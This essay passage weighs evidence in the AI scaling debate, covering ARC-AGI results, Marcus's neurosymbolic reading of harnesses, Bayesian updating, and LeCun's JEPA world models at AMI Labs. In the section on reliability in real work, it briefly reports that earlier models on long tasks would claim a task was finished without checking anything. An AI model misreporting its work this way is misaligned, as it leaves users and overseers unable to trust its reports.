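The organisers of the ARC Prize say that a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games are closed and fully predictable and the real world is neither. This fits the standard Chollet set after o3's result, when he said AGI would have arrived once people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By that standard, the test is whether he can keep producing new versions that models cannot quickly solve. Models took about five years to pass 50% on the first version,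 nine months on the second and less than six months on the third. The comparison is rough because the scores do not measure exactly the same thing, but one would not expect the times to fall like this if models were only memorising.

### Scaling alone, or scaling with additions

The dispute over o3 is one case of an ambiguity that runs through the whole debate. In 2020, scaling mostly meant training a larger network on more text. Today's systems have additional parts:

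- *Reinforcement learning* changes the model's parameters according to whether its attempts succeed.
- *Search* means producing many possible answers and keeping the best.
- *Tools* let the model run a program, look something up or use a proof checker.
- A *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that carries out its requests and decides what information it receives.

A critic who said that more text would not be enough may still be right even if such a system succeeds. Carlini noted in 2025 that GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every test, despite costing much more to train and run. That is evidence for the modest claim that most AAAI respondents accepted, but not that language models are a dead end, because laboratories found other ways to improve them.

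Marcus goes further and argues that the improvements support his own position. In November 2026 he told the Spanish broadcaster Gustavo Entrala that companies have combined their models with conventional programming since late 2023. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he thinks they are too proud to admit this and find it easier to raise money with a simple story. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose harness Anthropic accidentally published in March. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus describes part of the harness as a large set of if-then conditions with 486 branch points and writes that the product is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He had earlier made a similar claim about o3 and xAI's Grok 4 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*.

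Lines of code are a bad measure of how much the harness contributes. Infobae cites a study that classified 98.4% of the published code as infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, explains that the model now supplies the knowledge that expert systems kept in their rules, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject.

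Marcus's term "neurosymbolic" is also very broad. The computer scientist Henry Kautz classified the ways of combining neural networks with symbols, and one of his classes includes ordinary language models, because their inputs and outputs are words, which are symbols. If every model with software around it counts as neurosymbolic, the success of commercial products can't be evidence for or against Marcus's view. In 1998 he made the stronger claim that the reasoning itself needs explicit rules and variables.

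Testing weak and strong models with both simple and elaborate harnesses could separate the contribution of the models from that of the software around them. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. With the same standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about five months, so most of that gain must come from better models. With the same model, OpenAI's adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9%, so the harness also matters a great deal. But the adapter preserved the model's reasoning and didn't give it rules for solving puzzles, so this part of the gain supports Marcus only in the weak sense that conventional software was useful.

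Better evidence for him comes from Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program AlexNot has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which Case and Danger say is better than either alone. But two different solvers usually beat one because they fail on different puzzles, so a proper control would combine the neural system with a second, unrelated neural system. Larger models have also scored much higher, at a much higher price. The result supports symbolic methods as a cheap addition to neural systems, which is all Case and Danger claim, since they do not want the field to return to symbols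 alone.

Marcus's description of his opponents is partly fair. Infobae reports that in February 2026 Dario Amodei restated his 2017 hypothesis that ingenuity and new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training. But Amodei counts reinforcement learning among the things to scale. He would agree that Anthropic does more than enlarge a text predictor, but he would not see this as a concession to Marcus.

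### How far one result should move an opinion

The ambiguity makes a large difference to how much a success like Astra's should change somebody's mind. Suppose a reader thinks a critic is probably right, with odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. She then learns of a result to which she had given a 60% chance if the critic was wrong and a 10% chance if he was right. It is six times likelier if he is wrong, so her new odds are

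3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2.

Odds of 1 to 2 are a credence of 33%. She should now think that the critic is probably wrong.

Now suppose the critic's claim was vaguer, and she had given the result a 40% chance even if he was right. The result is then only 1.5 times as likely if he is wrong, so her odds that he is right become 3/1 × 1/1.5, or 2 to 1. Her credence that he is right falls only from 75% to 67%.

A ratio of about six might be reasonable when Astra's score is used to test the claim that systems built on language models can't adapt to unfamiliar tasks. A ratio of 1.5 is already generous for the claim that training on more text will not be enough by itself, because Astra had much more than extra text. The ratio is close to 1 for the claim that language models cannot learn how the physical world behaves, since a game made of coloured squares hardly tests it.

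The vague claim is safer for the critic, but a model's failure also supports it less. If Astra had done badly, the reader evaluating the precise critic's claim would have multiplied her odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and reached 6.75 to 1. For the vague critic's claim, she would have multiplied them by only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and reached 4.5 to 1. So a critic who says after every success that his claim was only about pure scaling should not present every failure as strong confirmation.

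She has to choose these probabilities before she sees the result, because afterwards almost anyone can persuade herself that a success was compatible with her view all along. An optimist can do the same with a failure.

### Reliability in real work

The critics' best current evidence comes from ordinary work, where tasks are long, instructions are incomplete and nobody scores the results. The Infobae columnist recalls that until 2025 a model working through ten steps by itself would stray from the task. It would report a task as finished without checking anything, or lose information about what had happened in the middle of a long job. His team corrected these faults with rules outside the model, roughly as Marcus had recommended. It is unclear how many of those rules better models will still need.

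Higher test scores do not always make a model more useful. In *AI #197*, thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical respects, and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with Ramez Naam's comparison of test results with laboratories' internal work.

Research would be a harder test than puzzles because nobody knows the answers beforehand. According to thezvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it may imminently meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A company can face legal claims over a misleading filing, so this deserves more attention than a remark in an interview, but it is still a statement about what may happen, from a company with shares to sell. If Anthropic does meet the definition, and outsiders can confirm it,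 critics who say that language models can't do real research will have lost their best argument. Their case will be stronger if the acceleration fails to appear, or appears only in tasks that a computer can grade.

### Learning from the physical world

LeCun also argues that text leaves out what people learn from experience. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this. He said that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly. Online discussion of his example might explain some of that success, but models also answer many variations on it, so text evidently contains more about the physical world than he had thought.

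He has also tried to put a number on what text leaves out. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which her eyes have sent her brain about 20 million bytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A large language model had then read about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a fiftieth of the child's total. In later talks he assumed 2 million bytes per second for the child and a larger collection of text for the model, which made the two totals about equal, at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The comparison is weak evidence by itself because the ratio can fall from fifty to one when the assumptions change, although it is still striking that a child takes in so much in four years.

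The number of bytes a learner receives also doesn't measure how much it learns. One second of video looks much like the next, and people who have been blind from birth become as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun replies that repetition helps a learner discover what stays the same, and that blind children also explore the world by touch and hearing. A better objection is that developers can train transformers on images, video and robot data as well as text. If that works, his argument counts only against training on text alone.

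LeCun's latest examples are about driving and robots. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his reply to Musk, who had described the reported Riemann proof as superintelligence. LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but no car has reached level 5, the ability to drive anywhere a person could, despite billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

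People replied that the teenager has had 17 years of experience before the first lesson and that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. Both points are correct, but the taxis work only in areas their operators have approved, so they fall short of level 5. LeCun's argument relies on the years before the first lesson, because he thinks a child acquires a general understanding of how things move, which makes driving easy to learn.

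His examples show that AI is still poor at learning physical skills quickly. They are weaker evidence about language models, because most self-driving systems are not language models. If driving is hard for every kind of neural network, it will also be hard for LeCun's alternative. If AGI means only intellectual work, robots' physical skills are irrelevant.

### AMI Labs and the alternative

LeCun is now testing his own proposal. He left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years and started AMI Labs, a company in Paris that builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

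His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A language model predicts the next token directly. A JEPA model first converts what it observes, such as a few seconds of video, into a list of numbers that summarises it, then predicts the summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, and concentrate on whether a nearby car will turn. If the model is also given a possible action, it can predict the result, so a robot can compare several actions and choose the one that leads closest to its goal.

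Such a model can easily make perfect but useless predictions by giving every scene the same summary. Much of the research on JEPA is about preventing this collapse while keeping the summaries informative.

In June 2025, before LeCun left Meta, his colleagues there presented V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, though still far from what an eight-year-old can do.

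AMI Labs has much more money than most rivals to the main approach. It raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, announced in March 2026, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Temasek. Their investment shows that a prominent critic can get a serious trial of his idea, but not that they believe him. An investor who saw a 4.5% chance that the company would be worth $100 billion, and otherwise expected it to be worth nothing, would consider $4.5 billion a fair price. Nvidia also sells chips to companies that train language models, so it can profit whichever side is right.

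The results so far are scientific papers. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May gave theoretical support to what JEPA models learn to predict, but also showed that current models remain brittle. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in a study published at the end of October that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If other researchers confirm this, it will be good evidence that LeCun's method is more efficient at forming such a picture, but it would not show that language models can never do as well. How much the result matters will also depend on how the study measured a picture of the world.

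There is little practical use to judge yet. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* describes AMI's partnership with the healthcare company Nabla. But Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that Michael Rabbat, one of AMI's founders, said the company was still researching and building, and that AMI has announced no product plans or timetable. World Labs, a competitor run by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, already has a product that generates three-dimensional scenes, but it uses a different method, so its success would be little evidence for JEPA.

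Without a timetable, nobody can say when a lack of results should start to count against LeCun. A young company can reasonably need more than a year to produce results, and he waited much longer for neural networks to succeed. A fair test would give a JEPA system and a system built on a language model the same robot and the same few hours of practice, then have both clear up a kitchen that neither has seen.
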